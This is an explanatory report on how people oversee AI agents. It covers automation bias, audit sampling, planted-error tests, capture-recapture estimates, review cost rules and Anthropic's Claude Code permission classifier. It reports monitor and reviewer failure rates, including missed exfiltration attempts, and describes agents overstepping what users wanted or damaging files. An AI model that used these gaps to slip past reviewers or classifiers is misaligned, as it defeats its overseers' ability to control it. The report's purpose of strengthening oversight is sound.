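In the online shop, a developer who used to write the checkout code would know how discounts, tax and refunds affect one another. After a year of approving an agent's changes, they might have forgotten much of this. A six-line fix would then look fine only because the developer no longer knew what it could break.

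*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Seeing the suggestion early makes this worse, because people tend to adjust their own view towards it (anchoring). People also become less vigilant when a system is usually right. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one regular AI user described checking the AI's work at first, then deciding after enough good results to leave the work to the AI.

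This is often a reasonable decision, but a faulty result can look the same as a correct one, so the person has no cue to start checking again. Another interviewee became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Experienced people also take shortcuts when they check an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, 12 of them at one company. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also did part of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and working through the plan with it. A study of only the final review will miss the errors that this preparation prevents.

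Asking another AI tool to explain the work doesn't necessarily make a reviewer's job easier. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI help with understanding code increased people's workload at every level of experience, whether the code was short or long. They had to check the AI's explanation as well as understand the code.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which companies treat a reviewer's approval as a sign of good work and train their agents on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

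Researchers have documented automation bias and complacency for decades, in many kinds of automated system. The claim that overseeing agents wears down people's judgement has less support, and rests more on self-reports and on studies of other AI use, such as essay writing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to AI caught about as many defects as those who seldom did. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since the heavy users may have been different to begin with. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and to settle the matter researchers would need to test the same reviewers repeatedly over months or years.

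### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Reviewers could counter anchoring by writing down their own view before they see the agent's. In the shop, the developer would work out what a basket with two discount codes should cost before opening the agent's report. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for agent work but do not test it.

Most existing tests involve single decisions in which an AI system recommends an answer. According to the review of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement first, or temporarily withholding information, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three measures of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

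Judging first is also harder with agent work. A doctor can form a view of an X-ray in a minute, but forming an independent view of a 20-page market analysis would mean doing much of the analysis. It would be more realistic to ask reviewers for a few predictions, such as roughly what last quarter's sales should be and which competitors the analysis must cover. Even this would take time, and people often dislike measures that slow them down.

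In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on work closer to what agents do. They showed 214 people an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks and planted an error in three of them. Before giving a final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, and a third group did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

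The researchers concluded that the question about assumptions worked best. In the raw results, people who answered it judged the work most accurately, but they were significantly better only than people who got the what-if question, and not significantly better than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the assumptions group's odds of judging accurately were less than half the control group's.

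The adjusted analysis also reversed another raw result, that people did worse on tasks with errors, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong judgements the wrong way round. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence for or against such questions. Participants also saw the draft before they answered, so the experiment did not test having people make their own judgement before seeing it.

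Participants thought the what-if question was the more helpful one, but the people who answered it accepted faulty work most often. Choosing a review tool from user ratings is therefore risky.

### Making a claim cheap to challenge

Explanations can make wrong work more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from explaining the assertions in plain language.

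Reviewers need evidence that would quickly expose a wrong claim. For the refund error, this could be a worked example with a charge, an equal refund and the resulting balance. For a contract summary, it could be each sentence shown next to the clause it describes.

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to help people check an agent's web research. It picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user can see this and correct the search on the page. In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed for tasks that participants completed correctly. Because the comparison covered only those tasks, it doesn't show whether people caught more errors.

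HANSEL also missed about one in seven of the pages that contained evidence. No selection from the agent's history can include a page that the agent should have visited but didn't. The specification display partly addresses this by listing the agent's assumptions and the information it could not find, which several participants valued.

Tests can also serve as evidence. In a user study reported in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people found AI-written code less demanding to evaluate when the assistant also gave them tests. But in *Position* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that tests are not independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. If an agent misunderstands refunds, its tests may repeat the mistake. A reviewer can avoid this by supplying the expected balance.

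Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that coding agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which gives reviewers more to read. Asking an agent for the smallest change that solves the problem may therefore be a simple way to make its work easier to check, although this too needs testing.

Of the remedies here, giving reviewers better evidence has been tested most directly with agents. So far it has saved reviewers time without clearly raising the share of errors they catch. The rise in misplaced confidence suggests that an interface should at least distinguish requirements that a program has confirmed from those the agent only reports as met, rather than marking both with the same green tick.

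### Fewer cases with more time for each

None of the experiments with agents described here varied the number of cases or the time allowed, so they don't show whether giving reviewers fewer cases helps, although it seems likely to. The 10.8 and 5.8 minutes in *Looks Fine to Me* don't show the effect of allowing more time either, because people chose how long to spend. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.

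In the monthly example, reviewers spend 2,000 hours on 10,000 outputs, or 12 minutes on each, and catch 180 of the 300 errors. In the same hours, they could spend 24 minutes on each of 5,000 outputs. But 5,000 outputs picked at random would contain only about 150 errors, so even perfect reviewers would catch fewer than before.

Spending longer on fewer cases helps only if the organisation can tell which cases are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the selected half contained 80% of the errors, or 240. Reviewers would have to catch more than 75% of them to do better than before. Extra time might make that possible for defects that a patient reader can find. It would probably help less with the 23 attempts in *Looks Fine to Me* that stopped at general checks, because rerunning the same example gives the reviewer no new information.

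### Practice and feedback

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying work without AI, to keep the knowledge they need to judge the agents' work. This is plausible because skilled programmers catch more errors, but that finding doesn't show that occasional practice would preserve such skill, or how much practice people would need.

Half a day of practice every two weeks would take about 5% of a reviewer's working time. To find out whether this is worth it, an organisation could give the practice to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' catch rates after six months.

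There is more direct evidence that feedback helps. After the first three tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence barely changed. About 91% of attempts included extra checks in both rounds, so more frequent checking doesn't explain the improvement. Participants got better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it, and their checks may also have become better targeted.

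Every participant got the feedback, so the researchers had no comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks, and some from discovering that the study contained traps. One participant reported checking harder in the second round after failing a task that had seemed fine.

To give reviewers similar feedback in ordinary work, an organisation could plant a few errors and tell people which ones they missed.

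## Measuring the errors that review misses

Planted errors can also help an organisation estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. So can auditing a random sample of accepted work, or comparing what two independent reviewers find. The organisation needs at least one of these methods because it can't work out the number from its own review log.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that when people check only some of the items, their findings put no limit on the errors in the rest unless the two groups can be assumed to be alike. Suppose people check 3,000 of a company's 10,000 monthly outputs and judge every one correctly. The company's records would look the same whether the other 7,000 were all right or all wrong. The company can safely assume the groups are alike if it chose the 3,000 at random, but most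 companies send people the cases that look risky.

Cutting review makes the log more misleading. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 180 of the 300 serious errors. If the company then reviews only a random half of the outputs, its reviewers will catch about 90. The log will show half as many errors as before, so the agents will seem to have improved, but escaped errors will rise from 120 to about 210. Unless the company measured escaped errors before the cut, it can't tell how much harm the cut did.

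### Auditing a random sample

The company first writes down what counts as a serious error and how many accepted outputs it will examine. It picks that many with a random number generator and gives them to auditors, who have more time than ordinary reviewers and don't know who approved the work.

Suppose the auditors examine *n* outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 outputs and an error rate of 3%, for example, it would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. At higher error rates it would be smaller still. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance:

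(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The table gives exact sample sizes. The first four come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and the last from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to false alarms. The hours are based on an assumed 30 minutes per audited output.

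| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 30 hours |
| 2% or more | 149 | 75 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.5% or more | 598 | 299 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 1,498 hours |

So 300 clean cases are enough to claim an error rate under 1%, and about 600 are enough to claim one under 0.5%. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes three-quarters as much time as the full monthly review in the example. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that choosing the cases more cleverly can't reduce the work by much unless the company assumes something about where the errors are.

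The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a company ran many such audits, the bound would be too low in at most one in 20. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this month's error rate is below the bound.

Manufacturers use the same reasoning in *acceptance sampling*. A buyer inspects some items from a batch and accepts the batch only if the number of defects is within a set limit. To calculate how many items to inspect, the buyer decides what defect rate would be intolerable and how much risk of accepting such a batch to allow. An audit that passes only if it finds no errors is acceptance sampling with a limit of zero.

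Such a strict plan often fails good work. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the rate the company wants to rule out, a sample of 300 contains at least one error 78% of the time. Even work with an error rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The company could instead examine 473 outputs and allow one error. Passing this test also rules out a rate of 1%, and work with an error rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time.

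The company has to choose its plan before it sees any results. If the true error rate is 1.2%, a sample of 300 has only a 2.7% chance of containing no errors, but a company that keeps drawing new samples has a 24% chance of getting a clean one within ten tries. If an audit finds errors and the company changes its agents or its review in response, it needs a fresh sample to test the change.

The rule of three also assumes that the outputs are independent. If an agent produces 300 invoices from one template, they are closer to one case than to 300, because a mistake in the template would affect them all.

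An audit of accepted work estimates the rate of missed errors, but the catch rate, the share of all errors that reviewers catch, can remain very uncertain. Suppose the auditors find four errors in 300 outputs, or 1.3%. That rate suggests about 124 missed errors among the roughly 9,300 outputs the company accepted. Reviewers caught 180 errors, so their catch rate would be 59%. But four errors in 300 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.4% to 3.4%, which would put the catch rate between 36% and 84%.

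A low rate of escaped errors can also hide a poor catch rate. If 1% of outputs contain an error, reviewers could miss half of those errors and still let errors through in only 0.5% of outputs.

### Sampling more of the risky work

Random samples contain few examples of anything rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a stream of 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are clearly defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two clear defects. If a company tested a reviewer on this sample, missing one defect would lower the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

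*Stratified sampling* means dividing the work into groups and deciding how many cases to take from each. Jarmak's test set might contain 40 routine cases, 40 borderline ones and 40 defects. In an audit, the company doesn't know which outputs are defective, so it has to group them by something it already knows, such as the task type or the amount of money involved.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 accepted outputs are large payments. A random sample of 600 would include only about 30 of them, and finding no errors in 30 payments rules out only error rates of about 10% or more. If the company instead samples 300 payments and 300 other outputs and finds no errors, it can support a claim that the error rate is under 1% in each group. This bound is weaker for the other outputs than the one from the random sample, which would have been close to 0.5%.

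To estimate the overall error rate, the company must weight each group's error rate by its share of the real work. Suppose the auditors find 12 errors in the 300 payments (4%) and three in the 300 other outputs (1%). Payments are only 5% of the work, so the correct estimate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.15%. Pooling the results would give 15 in 600, or 2.5%, which is too high because payments make up half the sample.

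Dividing the work into many groups requires much more review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that to rule out an error rate of 1% in every one of ten groups, with 95% confidence overall, the company would need 528 error-free cases in each group, rather than the 299 it would need for a single group.

### Planting errors

A company can measure the catch rate more directly by putting an error into work it has already verified and seeing whether reviewers notice. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this with research papers reviewed by AI. One paper reported a 2.25× speed-up in two places, and the altered version gave 2.5× in one of them. A careful reader could catch this because the correct figure was still in the results.

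For each planted error, someone should record the original output, the altered version, and the error's type and seriousness. A second person should confirm that the change really is an error. The altered output then joins the normal queue, and reviewers get credit only if they identify the planted error, not if they reject the output for some other reason.

The company also has to keep planted errors out of real use. It should put them only in copies that cannot be released, such as a separate branch of the code or an invoice that the payment system will refuse. After the review, the original goes forward whatever the reviewer decided, and someone checks that the number of altered copies withdrawn matches the number planted. Other agents shouldn't have access to the copies, because they might build on them.

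Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The catch rate *c* is 60%, and an approximate 95% interval is:

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*) = 60% ± 9.6 percentage points

If the same reviewers found 180 natural errors that month, a catch rate of 60% gives a best estimate of 180/0.6 = 300 errors in total, of which they missed 120. They would have missed about 77 if the catch rate were 70%, and 180 if it were 50%.

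The formula doesn't work when reviewers catch every error, but the rule of three does. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested a method of scoring AI code reviews on 12 fabricated claims, and the method rejected all of them. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3/12, or 25%, so the lower bound on its true success rate is only 75%.

Kwon's study also shows why repeated tests on the same errors add little evidence. The AI reviewers found planted defects in 22 of 24 trials when run one way and in 14 of 24 when run another. If the trials were independent, a difference this large would have only a 1.7% probability of arising by chance. But the 24 trials were three repeats on eight cases, and the repeats usually gave the same result. When Kwon took this into account, the probability rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% cutoff for a reliable difference. For the same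 reason, showing the same 20 planted errors to each of five reviewers gives less information about the catch rate than planting 100 different errors.

The more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the natural ones, the company will divide the 180 natural errors found by 0.8 and conclude that reviewers missed 45, when they missed 120. If the planted errors are so subtle that reviewers catch only 40% of them, the company will conclude that reviewers missed 270 natural errors.

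Testing reviewers with real past mistakes can help measure how many errors they miss. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers tested software inspectors by putting 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents. But someone eventually found every defect on a company's list, so these defects may still be easier to find than the ones nobody has found.

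The number of planted errors in each output matters too, at least for AI reviewers. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, found 94% of planted security flaws when each file contained one, but only 46% when each contained nine. *MultiVulnBench* reports the same pattern across 20,000 files. Planting many errors in one file to save time could therefore make an AI reviewer look much worse than it is. Planting too many may make human reviewers look better than they are, by making them more alert than usual.

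In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes checking for such bias by calculating the ratio of two miss rates, one for the agent's own errors and one for errors planted independently. If reviewers miss 40% of the agent's own errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 may mean that the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, or that the planted errors were too easy. In both cases, the catch rate on planted errors overstates the share of the agent's own errors that reviewers catch. To calculate the ratio, the company needs to have found some of the agent's own errors by other means, such as a thorough audit. Ghanem also recommends keeping the planted errors secret and changing them regularly.

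### Comparing two reviewers

A company can also estimate missed errors by having two people review the same work without seeing each other's findings. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors and reviewer B finds 30, including 20 that A also found. B found 20 of the 40 errors that A found, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If the 30 that B found are half of the total, there are about 60 errors. Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so they both missed about 10.

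total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30)/20 = 60

Ecologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many animals there are by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. Takamatsu and colleagues trace its use in software inspection to 1992. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, gives an estimate of 59.5 total errors in this example, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from almost none to about 20.

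The estimate assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. This assumption fails when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose there are another 40 errors that neither reviewer can recognise. A still finds 40 errors and B still finds 30, with 20 found by both, so the estimate remains 60. But the true total is 100, and they have missed 50 errors rather than 10.

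The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder than others for both reviewers to catch. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. Each would find about 45 errors, and both would find about 32 or 33 of the same ones. The formula would then give a total of about 62 instead of 100. The refund and timetable errors in *Looks Fine to Me* differed in difficulty by about this much.

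A company may see no sign in its results that a capture–recapture estimate is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many agent actions were missing from logs. In a test with real logging failures, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro then simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose actions that a third record, of the system's final state, could not show. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time.

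The record of the final state was essential even in the successful test. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. This suggests pairing reviewers who use different evidence. For the online shop, one reviewer could read the refund code while the other compares refunds with bank records.

However, both reviewers must look for the same errors. If A checks only the figures in a report and B checks only the wording, their findings will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. Two reviewers may also be too few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four. A company could more easily have four people review a sample of its work than all of it, but a small sample may contain too few errors for a useful estimate.

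### When people disagree about what counts as an error

All of these methods depend on someone judging correctly what is an error. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, 300 clean results support an error rate under 1.25% rather than under 1%, because the bound must be divided by 0.8. If they catch 60%, the bound rises to about 1.7%. An audit by ordinary reviewers working at their ordinary pace therefore makes the work look better than it is.

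If a planted error is actually harmless, reviewers may be wrongly marked down for accepting it. False alarms can distort capture–recapture estimates even more. Suppose the ten errors that only B reported turn out not to be errors. Then B found only 20 real errors, all of which A also found, so the estimated total falls from 60 to 40 and the estimated number of missed errors falls from ten to zero.

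Some disagreements have no clear answer. For example, two lawyers may differ on whether a contract summary should have mentioned a minor clause. Suppose auditors find no clear errors in 300 outputs but disagree about three of them. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1% if none of the three counts as an error and about 2.6% if all three do. The company should report both figures to show how much the bound depends on what counts as an error.

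Auditors can agree often and still miss errors. Jarmak points out that two auditors who pass everything agree 100% of the time but catch nothing. When errors are rare, even ordinary auditors agree mostly because they both pass nearly everything. Jarmak recommends recording each auditor's original judgement, the final decision and the version of the rules they used, so that the company can recalculate its results if it changes the definition of an error.

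### Signs that reviewers are checking

Audits and planted errors take time to give results, so a company also needs signs that it can watch from week to week. Ghanem proposes indicators for seven conditions of effective review:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch without AI help |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
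| Information | Missing fields in the records of decisions |
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record, and how often the two differ |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and override rate compared with the AI's measured error rate |
| Independence from the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
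| Authority to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

The easiest comparison to use is between the AI's error rate and the reviewer's *override rate*, the share of the AI's outputs or decisions that the reviewer rejects or changes. If audits show that 3% of an agent's outputs contain a serious error and a reviewer rejects or changes only 0.2%, that reviewer can't be catching more than about 7% of the errors. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

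A higher override rate is harder to interpret. If a reviewer rejected 3% of outputs at random, the override rate would equal the agent's error rate, but the reviewer would catch only 3% of the errors. The reviewers in the earlier example reject almost 7% of outputs, more than twice the error rate, and still miss 120 errors a month.

Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so nobody has yet shown that reviewers who score well on these indicators let fewer errors through. Ghanem also sets no thresholds for the indicators. A company that already audits its work and plants errors could test the indicators by checking whether teams with better scores catch a larger share of errors.

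## Deciding which actions and results a person must see

Once a company has measured how often its agents make errors and how many its reviewers catch, it can decide which cases a person should see. It makes sense to consider what an error would do before how likely it is. If an agent is 99% sure about a $50,000 payment and only 70% sure what to name a temporary file, the payment is still the one a person should check.

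*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent must ask a person for approval if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it would spend more than a set amount. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent needs approval for an irreversible action even when it is confident of success.

### Sorting work by consequence and reversibility

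How easily a company can reverse an action depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file does little harm if a recent backup exists. In the online shop, correcting a wrong price takes seconds, but customers may already have bought at that price. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a mistaken change to a shopping cart is easy to reverse, but if an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket by mistake, compensation may be the only remedy.

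The shop could sort its agents' actions like this:

| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a separate copy | Yes, by restoring the old version | The finished change |
| Change a price on the live site | Yes, except for orders that customers have already placed | Changes above a set percentage |
| Refund a customer | Sometimes, with effort and ill will | Refunds above a set amount |
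| Email every customer | No | The final text and recipient list, before sending |
| Delete the order database | Only from a backup | Nothing, because agents have no permission to do it |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicit rules for payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages, while low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards. It also recommends steering agents towards drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. The shop could, for example, hold every mass email for 30 minutes so someone has time to stop a bad one. These measures make mistakes easier to stop or undo, so fewer actions need approval.

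### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that an output contains an error, *r* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the company pays *c* and still bears the loss from the errors that reviewers miss, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Review is cheaper when:

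*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If the error rate is 3%, reviewers catch 60% of errors, and a review costs $15 (15 minutes at $60 an hour), each review has a 1.8% chance of catching an error (0.03 × 0.6). A review is therefore worth its cost if an error would cost more than about $830 ($15/0.018). The company should review a $5,000 refund but not a $40 expense claim.

The break-even loss depends on the catch rate as much as on the error rate. If reviewers catch only 39% of errors, as with silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, it rises to about $1,280. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule, in which an agent should ask for help when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of human labour/cost of an error). This rule assumes that the person always gets the answer right, which would put the break-even loss in the example at $500. A company that applied the rule with ordinary reviewers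 would therefore send them too many cases.

False alarms raise the break-even loss too. If reviewers reject 5% of correct outputs and each wrong rejection causes $40 of unnecessary work, the average cost of a review rises from $15 to almost $17, and the break-even loss rises to about $940. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a version of the rule that uses the error rate remaining after review. If 1% of entries are still wrong after review, reviewing entries that are already 99% accurate can't save money, however expensive an error would be.

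If outputs are all alike, the rule is to review all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how partial review can be cheaper when errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews. In its example, the harm expected from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The share depends on the assumed rate at which errors spread. The model treats all actions alike, so it can't be used to choose which fifth to review, but the company could start with the actions that most later work depends on.

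### Where averages mislead

Suppose that an error would cost $200 in 9,500 of the company's 10,000 monthly outputs and $20,000 in the other 500, which are large payments. The average loss is $1,190, which is above the break-even loss of $830, so a manager who used the average would review everything, spending $150,000 to prevent about $214,000 of losses. Reviewing only the payments would cost $7,500 and prevent $180,000 of losses.

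Sorting the work doesn't solve the problem for very rare losses. An action might have a one in 100,000 chance of destroying records worth $5 million. A $15 review that catches 60% of such errors prevents an expected loss of $30, so it pays. If the chance is really one in a million, the review prevents an expected loss of only $3 and doesn't pay. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 cases without such a loss to rule out the higher chance, so it probably can't tell which is right.

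The expected loss also doesn't show the risk of ruin. If agents take this action 20,000 times a year at the higher rate, the company has an 18% chance of losing the records at least once that year. Review would reduce this to about 8%. A company with $3 million in reserves might not survive the loss, so it can't count on good years to balance a bad one. It should first decide what yearly risk it can accept. To get below that, it may have to stop allowing agents to take the action or keep a separate backup.

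The value of *L* should include harm to outsiders, because a company that counted only its own losses would review too little. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

### Approving each action, stepping in, or reviewing the result

People can approve each action, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or examine only the finished result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 52.3% said they check the result after the agent has finished, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step. About 70% pay closer attention when the work is important or risky. But 42.1% sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

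Having a person approve each action can prevent harm if that person understands the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on files. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run.

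Even a person who understands every request can miss what the actions do together. The shop may let an agent read the customer list and upload files to a supplier's website, without wanting it to upload the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that shows what the next action would cause, given everything the agent has already done. People using it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log, but the study was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals.

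Asking a reviewer more often can also make each answer less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent all 125 test actions, most of them difficult, to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The safest policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so evidence that extra requests backfire has to come from studies of real people.

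A person who steps in only when they see a problem has fewer decisions to make, but they have to notice the problem in time. This does little to stop a deletion that takes a second or to catch a wrong number that looks normal.

Reviewing only the result usually takes the least effort, but it suits only reversible work whose result people can check, and it can miss side effects such as the renamed chat account.

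A person can also approve the agent's plan before it starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce fatigue and names the coding agent Devin as an example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of individual actions is already under strain. It discusses reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions, among other forms of oversight. Plan review and flagging work well together, because the agent may not follow the plan a person approved.

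### How users supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code and examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

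The agent also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation. People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

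Only 0.8% of the actions in the wider sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can reverse most changes. An agent that answers customers' emails would take a much higher share of irreversible actions.

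About 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper bound because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, so people were less involved in the tasks that are probably hardest to get right.

These figures describe what users did and can't show how many errors the agents made or how many the users caught. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more problems, or because they give the agent harder work. A user who approves everything and never interrupts leaves the same record whether the agent made no errors or ten that went unnoticed.

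Anthropic also reports that the success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is some evidence that people could safely intervene less as the agent improved. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so undetected defects could have counted as successes. For the wider sample, the researchers saw each action in isolation and could not see any later review by customers. To find out how supervision affects errors, a company would have to randomly assign users to different kinds of supervision and audit their finished work.

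### Replacing permission prompts with a classifier

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. It described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users had turned the prompts off. Auto mode replaces many prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

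The system first sorts actions by what they could do. It allows the agent to read and search files, since this changes nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which people can review later in the saved change history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first stage passes most of them, and a slower second stage reconsiders those the first would block. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must ask a person.

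Anthropic published these results for the complete system:

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that tries to help and goes too far, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced these false alarms by about 95% but let more dangerous actions through.

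At the time, Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. It then tested how careful people were in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits Turan's assumption that reviewers tire.

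Having people approve the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6%. If a person paid $60 an hour takes ten seconds to read an approval prompt, each prompt costs about 17 cents. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and there is no other check, the prompt is worth its cost when a dangerous command would cause a loss of more than about $12,000. With the classifier already in place, the loss would have to exceed about $290,000. A company deciding whether to keep a human check should therefore ask how many errors the reviewers catch that the other checks miss.

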